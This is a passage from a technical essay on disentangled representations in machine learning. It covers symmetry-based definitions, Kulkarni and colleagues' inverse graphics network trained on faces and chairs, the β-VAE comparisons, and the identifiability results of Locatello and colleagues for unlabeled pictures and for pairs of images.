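A step usually changes both the cosine and the sine, so the three-circle code does poorly on the count of coordinates that change. (The average is 1.8 rather than 2 because some neighbouring positions, such as columns 2 and 3, have the same sine.) Under the symmetry definition, the same code is disentangled in the strongest sense. The code (x, y, c) has a low count, but when a factor wraps around, its coordinate jumps from 9 to 0 between neighbouring columns.

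The symmetry definition also excludes two codes that counting doesn't. The packed number fails because a single line can't be split into three subspaces. The code with one coordinate for each state fails because the codes of its 1,000 states span 1,000 dimensions. A disentangled code spans at most 30, because each state's code is the sum of a piece for its column, a piece for its row and a piece for its colour, and there are only 30 such pieces.

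The other two entries are less reassuring. The code with x + y and x − y passes because the subspaces don't have to line up with the coordinates, and Higgins and colleagues explicitly accept any rotation of the axes. Each coordinate of this code mixes column and row, so the definition guarantees that separate directions exist but not that individual coordinates separate the two. The constant code also passes, as Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove, because it never changes and "do nothing" therefore matches every transformation. As with counting, a separate requirement to keep the information is necessary.

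### Turning an object in three dimensions

Under the symmetry definition, the three rotations that describe an object's orientation, one around each axis, can't each have their own subspace. Changes to separate subspaces must give the same result in either order, and rotations around different axes can give different results. For example, imagine a soup can standing on a table with its lid up. If you tip it a quarter turn towards you, then turn it a quarter turn clockwise around the line from you to the can, the lid ends up facing you. If you make the clockwise turn first, the lid ends up facing right. The three rotations therefore have to share one subspace, although this can still be separate from the subspace for colour.

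The conclusion depends on which changes count as transformations. If the can sits on a turntable bolted to a tilting arm, turning the table and tilting the arm give the same result in either order, because the arm carries the turntable's axis with it. Each can therefore have its own circle in the code. The azimuth and elevation in the face pictures that Whitney and colleagues used are settings of this kind, so their network's separate units for the two don't conflict with the definition on this point. However, the faces turn only part of the way round, so their rotations again don't form a group.

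### Choosing the split

The definition applies only after someone has chosen how to split the group, and the grid world allows several choices. If all moves across the grid form one subgroup and the colour changes form the other, a code can mix column and row within its position subspace and still count as disentangled. Higgins and colleagues consider this flexibility useful because some tasks need only the coarser split.

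A finer split can be useless. On a grid with six columns, the horizontal moves split again, into a group of two and a group of three, because a column's remainders after division by 2 and by 3 identify it. A code that recorded those remainders would count as disentangled, but nobody would want to look for the object that way. (Higgins and colleagues give four columns as their example, which doesn't work. Two groups of two contain only changes that undo themselves, and a step right on four columns does not.)

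A split can even mix position with colour. For example, "change colour and step right" can replace "change colour". Together with the ordinary moves, these combined changes still produce every transformation, and the matching code is (x − c, y, c), with x − c wrapped around. This is the soup can's slip code again, but here the dataset can't be used to choose between it and the plain code, because a group specifies which transformations are possible, not how often they happen. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a "natural" split and suggest that agents could discover it by acting and observing what stays the same.

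### Why single pictures are not enough

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues argue that a learner must act. The colour could step from red to green to blue and back to red in one world, and from red to blue to green and back to red in another. Both worlds produce the same pictures, so a learner that sees only single pictures can't tell how a step should change the code.

With three colours, this affects only the matching change, because the second world is the first one run backwards and the same encoder works for both. With four or more, it can also affect the encoder of a linear code. If the encoder places red, yellow, green and blue a quarter turn apart on a circle, in that order, but the world steps from red to green to yellow to blue, no matrix can carry out that step, and the colours need different places on the circle.

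The experiments fit the argument. Higgins and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder that adds noise to the code during training) on single pictures of the grid world. It learned separate coordinates for column, row and colour, but did not capture the wrap-around. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave a similar network four coordinates for a position, it used only two. *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation* (Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2020) found that standard variational autoencoders generally don't learn linear disentangled codes.

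Caselles-Dupré and colleagues then trained a network on triples consisting of a picture, a move and the next picture. Each move t had a matrix A, and training added the penalty

‖A r(w) − r(t·w)‖²

to the usual reconstruction error. The network learned both circles, and its matrices were very close to the ideal rotations. But the designers had supplied the split themselves by fixing which two coordinates each move could alter. When they let every move alter all four, the code was still linear, but it mixed the two directions of movement.

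Later methods require less from the designer. *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) learns from pairs of observations without labels for the transformations. On synthetic data, it recovered more than 99% of the variance in the true states up to a linear map, which can still mix factors. In *Disentangled Representation Learning through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery*, Dang-Nhu, Annabi and Argentieri (2026) prove that, under stated assumptions, an agent can identify the true split of its actions from interaction. Their method outperformed earlier linear approaches in three environments.

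Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also ran a small test of whether the codes were useful. They trained a classifier to identify the move from the codes before and after it. The disentangled codes did best when training examples were scarce, and the linear one did best when the classifier had to be simple. With enough data and a large enough classifier, every code reached 100% accuracy, including that of an ordinary autoencoder. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call the advantage "not very substantial". The test also gave the linear code a head start, because its training had already included the moves.

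### Walls, food and hidden objects

Many real changes have no inverse. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues mention the example of an agent eating an item. In *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023) show that adding one wall to a grid can stop its transformations from forming a group. A wrap-around grid of two by two cells has four distinct transformations: move across, move up or down, do both, or do nothing. These form the same group as the changes to two light switches. If a wall separates two cells in the same row and a blocked move does nothing, the number of distinct transformations rises to 26. In that row, a step left now ends in the same cell from either starting cell, so no single transformation can undo it for both.

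Dean and colleagues respond by dropping the requirement that every action have an inverse. Their definition keeps equivariance and separate parts of the code, but requires of the actions only that they can be combined. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) makes a similar assumption and trains an encoder so that a second network can infer the action from the codes before and after it. In one experiment, the agent could move an object but not turn it, and the code kept the object's position but dropped its orientation, which varied at random. Such training can therefore handle irreversible actions, but it may discard whatever the agent doesn't control.

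Hidden objects cause the same problem as the indistinguishable lights in the imaginary room, since several states of the world give the same picture. Higgins and colleagues reply that a viewer can move to get a better look. This works for a robot but not for a program that learns from a folder of photographs.

Even where the group fits the world, a trained model may not follow its rules. Movements across an open floor can all be undone and combined. In *World Models as Group Actions*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used these properties to test a leading video world model. Its simulated camera drifted when it should have stayed still, failed to return to its starting point after a movement and its reverse, and ended up in different places when the same overall movement was split into different steps. The videos still looked plausible. Extra training that penalised these errors in the code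 reduced them.

### The trouble with symmetrical shapes

*Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny, 2021) raises an objection that applies even to reversible changes. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. If one corner has a tiny nick, the pictures before and after the turn differ very slightly. A code with a separate subspace for orientation has to put them a third of a turn apart, so the encoder's output must jump between two nearly identical pictures. Neural networks normally compute continuous functions, which have no such jumps.

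Bouchacourt and colleagues prove that no continuous encoder can achieve this separation for every possible image when the transformations form a finite group. Real datasets contain only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the theorem doesn't rule out success on shapes that are far from symmetrical. In their experiments, variational autoencoders mostly separated rotation from shape when the data contained only handwritten 4s, but failed when the data included all ten digits. A network with the rotation built into two coordinates also failed on many of 2,000 simple shapes. The team could not rule out that a larger network with more training would succeed.

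Their alternative keeps equivariance but lets each transformation act on the whole code through its own operator, such as a matrix. This avoids the jumps and also handles rotations whose order matters. But it is a weaker basis for interpretation, because a person can apply the operator for "rotate" and see its effect, yet may still not find any coordinate that encodes the angle.

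## Faces and chairs: assigning one unit to the light and another to the pose

The packed number and the rotated code score well on the count because nothing ties a particular factor to a particular coordinate. Kulkarni and colleagues assigned factors to coordinates by hand in the same 2015 paper that restated the survey's remark as a definition. Their Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network reserves one coordinate for the direction a face is turned, one for its tilt and one for the light. The training procedure is designed to keep information about those three factors out of the other coordinates.

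### Graphics in reverse

Video game software draws a picture from a short description of the scene that lists its shapes, surfaces, positions and lights. Kulkarni and colleagues call this description a graphics code. People design these codes so that an artist can turn a chair without repainting it. As a result, most everyday transformations change only a few numbers. Inverse graphics is the attempt to recover the description from the picture.

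*Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (Yin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Larry Roberts's 1963 thesis on scenes made of blocks. In its system, a model that handles both images and text writes a program for the graphics software Blender, renders it, compares the result with the target picture and edits the program. In one example, a basketball overlaps a table, and the system fixes this by changing one number, the height, trying 0.8 and 0.7 before settling on 0.75. Learned scene models usually don't allow such a simple correction because, as *Thinking in Blender* (2026) points out, they typically store geometry, materials and lighting in a form that nobody can edit directly as a program.

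In 2015 most inverse-graphics methods used a hand-made renderer and searched for the description that best reproduced the picture. Kulkarni and colleagues wanted to learn from pictures both an encoder that produces the description and a decoder that renders it.

Their network is a variational autoencoder. For each coordinate, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and during training the decoder receives a random draw from the corresponding bell curve. Training minimises

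−log P(x | z) + KL(Q(z | x) ‖ P(z))

The first term falls as the reconstruction of the picture x from the code z improves. The second measures how far the encoder's bell curve Q is from a fixed target P, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With that target, the second term for one coordinate is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A coordinate with those values for every picture carries no information, so any coordinate that does carry information raises the second term above zero. Because codes are sampled at random from Q, training also favours a decoder that produces similar pictures from neighbouring codes.

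None of this determines which coordinate should hold the light. The disentangling comes from how Kulkarni and colleagues group the training pictures. NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, has published its reviews, and one reviewer suggested that the basic idea would work just as well with an ordinary autoencoder. Kulkarni and colleagues answered that variational training lets the network generate coherent new pictures.

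### One training step

The pictures are 150 by 150 pixels, or 22,500 numbers, and the code has 200 coordinates. The first is for the azimuth of the face, the second for its elevation and the third for the azimuth of the light source. The other 197 share everything else, such as the shape and texture of the face. One step of training goes like this:

1. Choose azimuth, elevation, light or "everything else", in proportions of about 1:1:1:10. The last group gets more batches because it has so many more coordinates to train.
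2. Take a batch of 20 pictures in which only the chosen property varies. For azimuth, the batch shows the same face under the same light, turned in different directions.
3. Encode all 20 pictures and average each coordinate over the batch.
4. Keep the coordinate (or group) that belongs to the chosen property, and replace every other coordinate by its average.
5. Decode the 20 altered codes and measure the reconstruction error.
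6. Use the error to adjust the decoder and, through the chosen coordinate, the encoder. The averaged coordinates get no signal from the reconstruction error. Each gets a small push towards its average instead, equal to its distance from the average times 1/100.

Suppose three pictures of a face turned left, ahead and right have, early in training, azimuth coordinates of −4, 1 and 6 and elevation coordinates of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6. The face has the same tilt in all three, so the elevation coordinate is partly encoding the turn. Averaging replaces each elevation coordinate with the mean, and the decoder receives (−4, 2.3), (1, 2.3) and (6, 2.3). The decoder then has to learn to draw the turn from the azimuth coordinate alone, and the encoder can reduce the error only by encoding the turn better in that coordinate.

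But the averaging happens only during training, and in the finished encoder's raw output the elevation coordinate might still drift as the face turns. The push works against this drift. In the example, it moves the outer two elevation values towards 2.3 with a strength of 0.003 and leaves the middle one unchanged. It also makes the other 197 coordinates less likely to encode a second copy of the pose, which could otherwise form in the batches of different faces, where those coordinates receive the full reconstruction signal.

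The push is the gradient of half the squared distance from the average. Like slow feature analysis, it therefore does not favor changing fewer coordinates, but this does no harm here because the designers have already decided which coordinate may change. The push weakens as the distance shrinks, so the other coordinates should end up nearly but not perfectly still. Kulkarni and colleagues also had to keep the push weak, since a strong one can overwhelm the reconstruction goal. They found by experiment that scaling it by 1/100 worked well.

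### What the sorted batches rule out

This procedure excludes the codes for which the count failed in the imaginary room. A constant code can't reconstruct anything. A code that packs the whole scene into the azimuth coordinate fails when a batch varies in elevation, because the averaging erases the differences. A code that mixes azimuth and elevation across two coordinates loses the variation in one of them in every azimuth batch.

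The drawback is that someone has to sort the pictures into batches. The network never receives the angle of a face, but the designers must know which property varies in each batch and choose the coordinate for it. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues made a similar choice for the grid world when they fixed which coordinates each move could alter. *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016) notes that the synthetic faces gave Kulkarni and colleagues an unusual ability to constrain all the factors of variation.

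One reviewer doubted that the method could ever apply to real data. Kulkarni and colleagues replied that it needs only batches in which one thing changes, such as photographs of one object under different lights. That requirement is reasonable for studio photographs but less so for a collection of holiday photos. Yang, Reed and colleagues (2016) went beyond computer-generated faces in a follow-up, *Weakly-supervised Disentangling with Recurrent Transformations for 3D View Synthesis*. They trained a network to rotate an object step by step from a single image, and tested it on human faces from the Multi-PIE dataset and on chairs. The network separated identity from pose without full supervision.

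The sorting also says nothing about how the 197 remaining coordinates should divide their work. If training succeeded perfectly, a change of pose or light would alter one coordinate, but swapping one person's face for another's could alter all 197. Averaged over pairs in the proportions of the training batches, the count could be as high as

(1 + 1 + 1 + 10 × 197) / 13 ≈ 152

In a video of one face that only turns, tilts or passes through changing light, one change at a time, the same code would change an average of one coordinate per step. Whitney would accept that changing one person into another takes many coordinates, since he wants short descriptions only for common transformations, and people don't turn into each other in videos. But Kulkarni and colleagues also list expression among the properties that the 197 coordinates represent. A smile is one of the most common changes in a real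 video of a face, and their method doesn't give it its own coordinate.

### Faces under new light

Kulkarni and colleagues trained the network on about 12,000 batches of faces from a 3D face model. To test it, they encoded a picture from outside the training set, changed one of the first three coordinates, kept the other 199 fixed, and decoded the result. The example pictures show the same face lit from another side, tilted or turned. Whitney calls the ability to make these changes proof that the representation is disentangled.

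Changing one coordinate is enough to make the decoded face turn, which is good evidence about the decoder. But the sparse-change definition is about how many coordinates the encoder changes when a real face turns. A decoder could respond properly to the azimuth coordinate even if the encoder changed fifty others every time the head turned.

They tested the encoder in part by plotting the true azimuth, elevation and light direction against the values of the corresponding coordinates for a random selection of test pictures. The plots for elevation and light look smooth, but the one for azimuth jumps where the face looks straight ahead, as if the encoder treated the left-facing and right-facing halves of the range separately. A small turn of the head past the midpoint therefore produces a large change in the code. Counting the coordinates that change doesn't detect this jump, because only one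 changes either way. Whitney's own standard for interpretability is stricter, since it requires common transformations to be smooth and monotonic in the code.

Bouchacourt and colleagues' objection about symmetrical shapes doesn't explain the jump. Their argument applies only when two different orientations produce nearly the same picture, but a face turned left is the mirror image of the face turned right and easy to tell from it. A smooth azimuth coordinate was possible, but training didn't produce one.

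Kulkarni and colleagues also trained an identical network in the ordinary way, without sorted batches, to see whether disentanglement would arise by itself. This network had no coordinate reserved for azimuth, so they encoded a batch in which only azimuth varied and picked the coordinate with the largest variance. Changing that coordinate turned the face much less convincingly. They concluded that explicit disentanglement is "critical" for drawing new views.

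One reviewer called this comparison "a bit of a straw man", and two others made a similar point. An ordinary network may well store azimuth as a direction that runs across many coordinates. In the rotated code for the imaginary room, changing u alone disturbs both the lamp and the blind, but changing u and v together in the right proportion flips only the lamp. The reviewers wanted Kulkarni and colleagues to find such a direction, by linear regression or a similar method, and move the code along it. Kulkarni and colleagues promised to include that test, but Whitney's thesis, dated January 2016, still has only the comparison with a single coordinate. They therefore showed that no single coordinate in the ordinary network controls azimuth well, but not that the network lacks the information or that the information would be hard to use.

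### Chairs from all sides

The chair experiment was harder. The dataset contains 1,357 computer models of chairs, from office chairs to wicker ones, each rendered from 30 directions around a full circle at two elevations. Training used about 1,200 chairs and excluded every view of the other 150 or so. This time only azimuth had its own coordinate, and the other 199 coordinates represented everything else.

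Given one picture of each, the network could turn some unfamiliar chairs fairly smoothly through many intermediate views. For others it produced distinct pictures at only a few angles, which Kulkarni and colleagues compare to the keyframes of an animation. It also had to fill in the parts the original picture didn't show. In one example, it gave a chair arms when the picture didn't make clear whether the chair had any.

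A single coordinate that gives every direction around a full circle its own value must jump somewhere, as on the wrap-around grid. Using two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, would have avoided the jump. Chairs that look alike from several sides add the difficulty that Bouchacourt and colleagues describe. Either problem could have contributed to the keyframes, although Kulkarni and colleagues did not test for a cause.

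The one number reported for the chairs is a mean squared reconstruction error of 2.7722 × 10⁻⁴ on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, or a typical error of about 1.7% of the range per pixel. A reviewer objected that the pictures contain a lot of white space, which is easy to predict. If a chair filled a fifth of the frame and all of the error fell on it, the typical error on the chair would be about 3.7%. The number measures how well the network copies a picture, which an entangled autoencoder can also do.

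### Nobody counted the changes

The chair error is the only numerical score in the paper. The paper offers only example pictures as evidence for new lighting, new poses, the rotation of chairs and the comparison with ordinary training. It plots the encoder's output but reports no correlation or average error, though a reviewer asked for a measure of how accurately the network estimates pose. Kulkarni and colleagues told the reviewers that changing two factors at once worked "pretty well", with more noise, but gave no figures.

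Neither the paper nor the thesis reports the expected number of coordinates that change, even though Whitney gives that number as the criterion for video and describes the training as directly targeting the definition. The team had already computed the variance of every coordinate over a batch of turning faces to find the ordinary network's azimuth coordinate. The same calculation on their own network would have shown whether the other 199 coordinates stayed nearly constant. Bouchacourt and colleagues later made this measurement in their test with all ten digits and found that rotation changed many coordinates.

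The claims became more modest. In the preprint's abstract, the model "learns an interpretable representation", while in the published abstract it "aims to learn" one. Whitney's thesis concludes that the code is "fairly disentangled".

The network's best score comes from other researchers, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), who trained a ten-coordinate version in *β-VAE* on pictures of hearts, ovals and squares that varied in position, size and rotation. Their test takes pairs of pictures that agree in one factor, such as size, and differ in the others. It averages the absolute change in each coordinate over many pairs, and a linear classifier predicts from these averages which factor stayed the same. If size has its own coordinate, that coordinate hardly changes between pictures of the same size, so the classifier can easily identify size as the shared factor.

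| Code | Accuracy | Pictures sorted by factor during training? |
|---|---|---|
| True factors | 100% | – |
| Inverse graphics network | 99.3% | yes |
| β-VAE | 99.2% | no |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9% | no |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% | no |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 61.6% | no |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% | – |

This is evidence that sorted batches work, and unlike the re-rendered faces, it concerns the encoder. But the test is less strict than the count, because it doesn't lower a code's score for storing one factor in several coordinates. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, scores almost 85%, although Higgins and colleagues say that its components don't generally line up with the factors. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) reports that the original scores left out shape. It also repeated the experiment and found a smaller advantage for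 β-VAE over the ordinary autoencoder.

The β-VAE in the table is a variational autoencoder that multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1 (here 4), which increases the penalty for storing information in the code. It nearly matched the inverse graphics network without training on sorted pictures. It used two coordinates for rotation, apparently a cosine and a sine. Higgins and colleagues found that its coordinates very often matched factors that people would name, though nothing guarantees this. The method can blur the pictures and lose factors that change only a few pixels.

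For faces, Higgins and colleagues compared the methods only by their pictures, and reprinted the inverse graphics network's pictures from the original paper. They judged that every method, including the ordinary variational autoencoder, separated lighting and elevation, but that the ordinary autoencoder and the inverse graphics network both had difficulty turning a face smoothly. If they are right, Kulkarni and colleagues based their comparison with ordinary training on the factor that ordinary training handles worst, and "critical" is too strong a word for lighting and elevation.

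*InfoGAN* (2016) also reports separate controls for azimuth, elevation and lighting without sorted batches. Its generator draws pictures from random numbers, and training makes a few of those numbers recoverable from the picture. The published examples are those from five runs that most closely matched earlier supervised results, so they show that the method can find these controls but not how often it does. On chairs, both InfoGAN and β-VAE learned a control for width. The inverse graphics network couldn't have given width its own coordinate, because nobody had made batches for width.

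### Swapping one coordinate between frames

Whitney's thesis ends by proposing to stop telling the network which transformation is active. The 2016 model by Whitney and colleagues partly implements this proposal. It rebuilds a frame from the previous frame's code with one coordinate swapped in, which resembles the averaging procedure with a batch of two. The unselected coordinates are again the same for both pictures, but their values come from the earlier frame instead of an average. More importantly, the gating head selects the coordinate for each pair, whereas the designers of the inverse graphics network chose it in advance.

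Dropping the labels reopens some loopholes they had closed. Besides packing, it allows codes like the soup-can code in which position and label angle exchange coordinates at nightfall. A gating head could select one coordinate for the azimuth of faces lit from the left and another for faces lit from the right, and every pair would still need only one swap. Labels prevent this by keeping azimuth in the same coordinate. The example pictures suggest that the network didn't use these loopholes, but a few test faces can't establish that for all faces.

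The model also has no equivalent of the small push towards the average. The decoder never receives the later frame's other coordinates, so nothing directly requires them to match those of the earlier frame. Training limits how many coordinates the decoder needs to draw the change, but the encoder may change more than that. And because the earlier frame's code has to supply everything else in the later frame, it can include a forecast. The swapped coordinate then only has to supply what can't be predicted from the earlier frame. A ball that always fell straight down at the same speed wouldn't need one, even though its position changed in every frame.

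Whitney and colleagues still had to arrange the data. The network receives no label for what changed between two faces, but each pair is designed to differ in just one thing, which matches the single coordinate the network may swap. Breakout is a more natural test because the frames come from actual play by a trained game-playing network, but the researchers still had to choose how many coordinates could change. They allowed three, which is just enough if the paddle's sideways movement and the ball's sideways and vertical movements each have their own coordinate. However, a brick may also disappear in the same frame. Later methods infer from a pair of pictures which factors changed.

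## Pairs of images: when sparse change is enough to recover the factors

Kulkarni and colleagues sorted their pictures by hand, and Whitney and colleagues got separate units from unsorted pairs for a few example faces. Neither result shows whether a training method will reliably find the true factors. A code is identifiable if enough data and some stated assumptions guarantee that it can be recovered, apart from harmless differences such as whether the ball's position comes first or third in the code, or whether its value increases to the left or to the right.

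Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, distinguish two guarantees. Statistical identifiability means that every successful training run produces the same code, and structural identifiability means that this code also matches the factors behind the data. Disentanglement needs the structural guarantee because a method could mix the lamp with the blind in the same way on every run.

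### Rotating two Gaussian factors

Suppose pictures of a room vary in the position of a ball, z₁, and the brightness of the light, z₂. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of a combination is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

It depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of combinations is round and looks the same after any rotation. The rotated numbers

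u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are therefore also independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that undoes the rotation and then draws the room will produce the same pictures from (u, v), in the same proportions, as the original decoder produces from (z₁, z₂). No number of single pictures can favour one code over the other, although a change of light alters one coordinate of the first and both coordinates of the second.

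Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem isn't peculiar to bell curves. Given two or more independent factors with any continuous distribution, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that almost everywhere each new coordinate depends on every factor, yet the distribution of codes stays the same. The proof constructs such a mixture:

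1. Replace each factor by its percentile.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a bell curve.
3. Rotate the result so that every new coordinate mixes all the factors.
4. Reverse the first two steps.

For example, suppose position and brightness are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A position of 0.5 and a brightness of 0.9 become (0, 1.28) on the bell curve, (0.91, −0.91) after the rotation above, and (0.82, 0.18) at the end. If the brightness falls to 0.5 and the ball stays where it is, both coordinates change, and the new code is (0.5, 0.5). A code that disentangles position and brightness therefore entangles the factors of this mixture, and single pictures fit both descriptions equally well.

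The theorem is about arbitrary datasets. A network may still succeed on a particular one, because real pictures have structure and networks learn some solutions more readily than others. β-VAE's success on hearts, ovals and squares is therefore compatible with the theorem, but it must depend on assumptions about something besides the pictures' distribution. Locatello and colleagues want researchers to make those assumptions explicit.

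Nelson and colleagues give an example of assumptions that are almost enough to recover the factors. They assume that equal changes in the factors produce roughly equal changes in the picture. This excludes the stretching and squeezing in the percentile construction and leaves only rotations, reflections and shifts. If the factors are also independent and not Gaussian, an older method called independent component analysis can find the right rotation. For example, two uniform factors fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates, u and v, that are not independent, because v must be near the middle of its range when u is extreme.

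They prove that an autoencoder can then nearly recover the factors from single pictures if it reconstructs them perfectly and its decoder also roughly preserves distances. In a test on four datasets, with settings chosen using the true factors, their method averaged 0.65 for modularity (whether each coordinate encodes only one factor), compared with 0.59 for β-VAE. On photographs of a real robot arm, it scored 0.44 and β-VAE 0.45. Changes in light also make the distance assumption harder to satisfy. In the imaginary room, the same movement of the ball changes the pixels 4.5 times as much at the highest light level as at the lowest.

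### Twelve thousand models without labels

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on single pictures. They used six variants of the variational autoencoder, each with its own penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, and tried six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. (A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values.)

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, and its effect was large enough that a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

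This matters more because the lucky runs are hard to recognise without labels. Scores that can be computed without them, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relationship with disentanglement. Settings that had done best on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another dataset in only 59.3% of trials, barely better than chance. The theorem gives reason to expect this kind of instability, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of it comes from the ambiguity and how much from ordinary training difficulties.

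### How pairs break the tie

Suppose all 80 states of the imaginary room are equally common. With single pictures, one could assign the 80 combinations of switch, blind and ball settings to the states in any order, and every combination would still be equally common. Pairs of pictures in which exactly one factor changes rule out almost all of these assignments.

If any two of three pictures A, B and C can occur as a pair, the same factor must account for all three differences. If A and B differed in the blind, and A and C in the ball, then B and C would differ in both and could not occur as a pair. A list of which pictures occur together is therefore enough to group the ten pictures that differ only in the ball's place, without any labels for the ball. A code must be (s, b, p), apart from the order of the coordinates and the names of their settings, if it has three coordinates with two, four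 and ten settings, gives every state its own combination, and changes in exactly one coordinate for every pair.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved a similar result for continuous factors. In their model, a scene has d factors, and a function g turns them into a picture. To make the second picture of a pair, k of the factors get new random values and the other d − k keep their old ones. The learner receives both pictures, but not the values of the factors or any label for what changed. The theorem makes these assumptions:

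1. The factors are independent and continuous, and the new values come from the same distribution as the old.
2. The function g is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so different scenes never produce the same picture.
3. The number k is the same for every pair, and the learner knows it.
4. The shared factors vary enough. For each factor, there must be some chance that two randomly chosen pairs have only that factor in common among those they keep fixed.
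5. The supply of pairs is unlimited.

Any model that meets the same conditions and reproduces the distribution of pairs then has one coordinate for each factor, and that coordinate depends only on that factor. The coordinates may be in any order, and each may be stretched or reversed.

The reason is easiest to see for k = 1. When only the light changes, exactly one coordinate of the code changes, and smoothness and invertibility ensure that it is always the same one. If the ball changed that coordinate too, the other d − 1 coordinates would depend on only d − 2 factors, and the code would not be invertible. So each factor has its own coordinate, which depends on nothing else because changing the other factors leaves it unchanged.

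For larger k, the proof uses overlaps between sets of fixed factors. If a coordinate stays fixed whenever the light and the ball do, it can depend only on those two. If it also stays fixed whenever the light and the blind do, it can depend only on the light.

The fourth assumption is stricter than necessary. Two sets of d − k factors can overlap in a single factor only if k is at least (d − 1)/2. With five factors, for example, at least two would have to change in every pair. Taken literally, the theorem doesn't cover pairs in which only one of four or more factors changes, which is the case closest to the light switch. But the argument for k = 1 works without this assumption, and for larger k, the overlap of more than two sets can isolate a single factor.

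The assumptions exclude all the awkward codes from the earlier examples:

| Code | Why the theorem excludes it |
|---|---|
| A constant | It can't reproduce pictures that differ. |
| One coordinate for each state | The coordinates aren't independent, since only one can be 1 at a time. |
| A single packed number | A smooth, invertible function can't pack several continuous factors into one number. |
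| Two factors rotated by 45 degrees | Two coordinates change when only one factor does. |
| Position and label angle swapped at nightfall | A pair that spans nightfall changes three coordinates when only the light differs. |

Sparse change decides the outcome only in the last two rows. The first three codes fail the other requirements. The theorem also doesn't cover an actual light switch, because a switch has two settings rather than a continuous range. For discrete factors, something else must prevent packing, such as the fixed number of settings for each coordinate in the imaginary room.

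### Comparing two codes and averaging them

Locatello and colleagues turned the idea into a modified β-VAE, which they call Ada-GVAE. It doesn't need to know k. One training step goes like this:

1. Encode both pictures, which gives two bell curves for each coordinate.
2. Measure how far apart the two curves are, using the KL divergence δᵢ = KL(q(zᵢ | x₁) ‖ q(zᵢ | x₂)).
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest δᵢ.
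4. Replace the two curves by their average in every coordinate below the threshold, and leave the other coordinates alone.
5. Decode both altered codes, and adjust the networks to reduce the two reconstruction errors and the usual β-VAE penalty.

Suppose the code has three coordinates, every bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the means differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5 between the two pictures. With equal variances, δ is the squared difference divided by twice the variance, which gives 0.02, 0.08 and 4.5. The first two values are below the threshold of 2.26, so the network averages those coordinates across the two pictures. The decoder must then use the third coordinate alone to draw everything that differs between them.

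Kulkarni and colleagues chose the active coordinate themselves, but here the network selects it and can get it wrong. If the second coordinate had really changed, by 0.8, its δ would be 1.28, still below the threshold, and the network would average the change away. Even with a disentangled encoder, the rule is only guaranteed to find the correct k if the changes are of similar size, so Locatello and colleagues' remark that it always does is too strong. With equal variances and no change in the shared coordinates, the smallest real change must be at least about 71% as large as the largest.

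### Sparser pairs, better scores

They compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 trained on single pictures, across five datasets. The single-picture models used the six methods of the 2018 study, each with six settings and 50 seeds per dataset. They made the pairs artificially, by picking factors at random and giving them new random values. Their main measure was the disentanglement score D from the imaginary room, which reaches 1 when no coordinate mixes factors. They used boosted decision trees as the probe.

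These are the median scores, as percentages, when the number of factors that could change varied at random from pair to pair:

| Dataset | β-VAE, single pictures | Best of the six single-picture methods | Ada-GVAE, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (hearts, ovals and squares) | 18.6 | 30.4 | 47.9 |
| SmallNORB (toys) | 28.0 | 32.7 | 33.8 |
| Cars3D (cars) | 22.5 | 27.8 | 54.0 |
| Shapes3D (objects in a coloured room) | 58.8 | 70.9 | 94.6 |
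| MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm) | 19.5 | 28.7 | 40.1 |

Pairs helped on every dataset, though barely on the toys. Locatello and colleagues conclude that their method learns disentangled representations "reliably", but this fits only the coloured room well. On the other four datasets, the median is below the 58% that the imaginary room's rotated code would get, and that code mixes the switch and the blind completely. (The comparison is rough, because the datasets have different numbers of factors.)

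The training pairs also helped to select good models, which is the more useful result for practice. Models with a low reconstruction error on the pairs tended to have a high disentanglement score, so the team could choose among runs without labels. Their models remained competitive with single-picture models even when the team used the true factors to pick the best of those.

Disentanglement scores were highest when only one factor could change. They fell steadily as more factors changed, approaching those of an ordinary β-VAE, which makes sense because the network had fewer shared coordinates to average. The theorem gives the same guarantee for every k it covers, but it assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it doesn't predict which pairs will be most useful to a real network.

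When only one factor changed, labeling that factor generally improved the scores further. But older methods that rely on labels did much worse when unlabeled factors also changed, because they averaged coordinates that should have differed.

### When everything drifts a little

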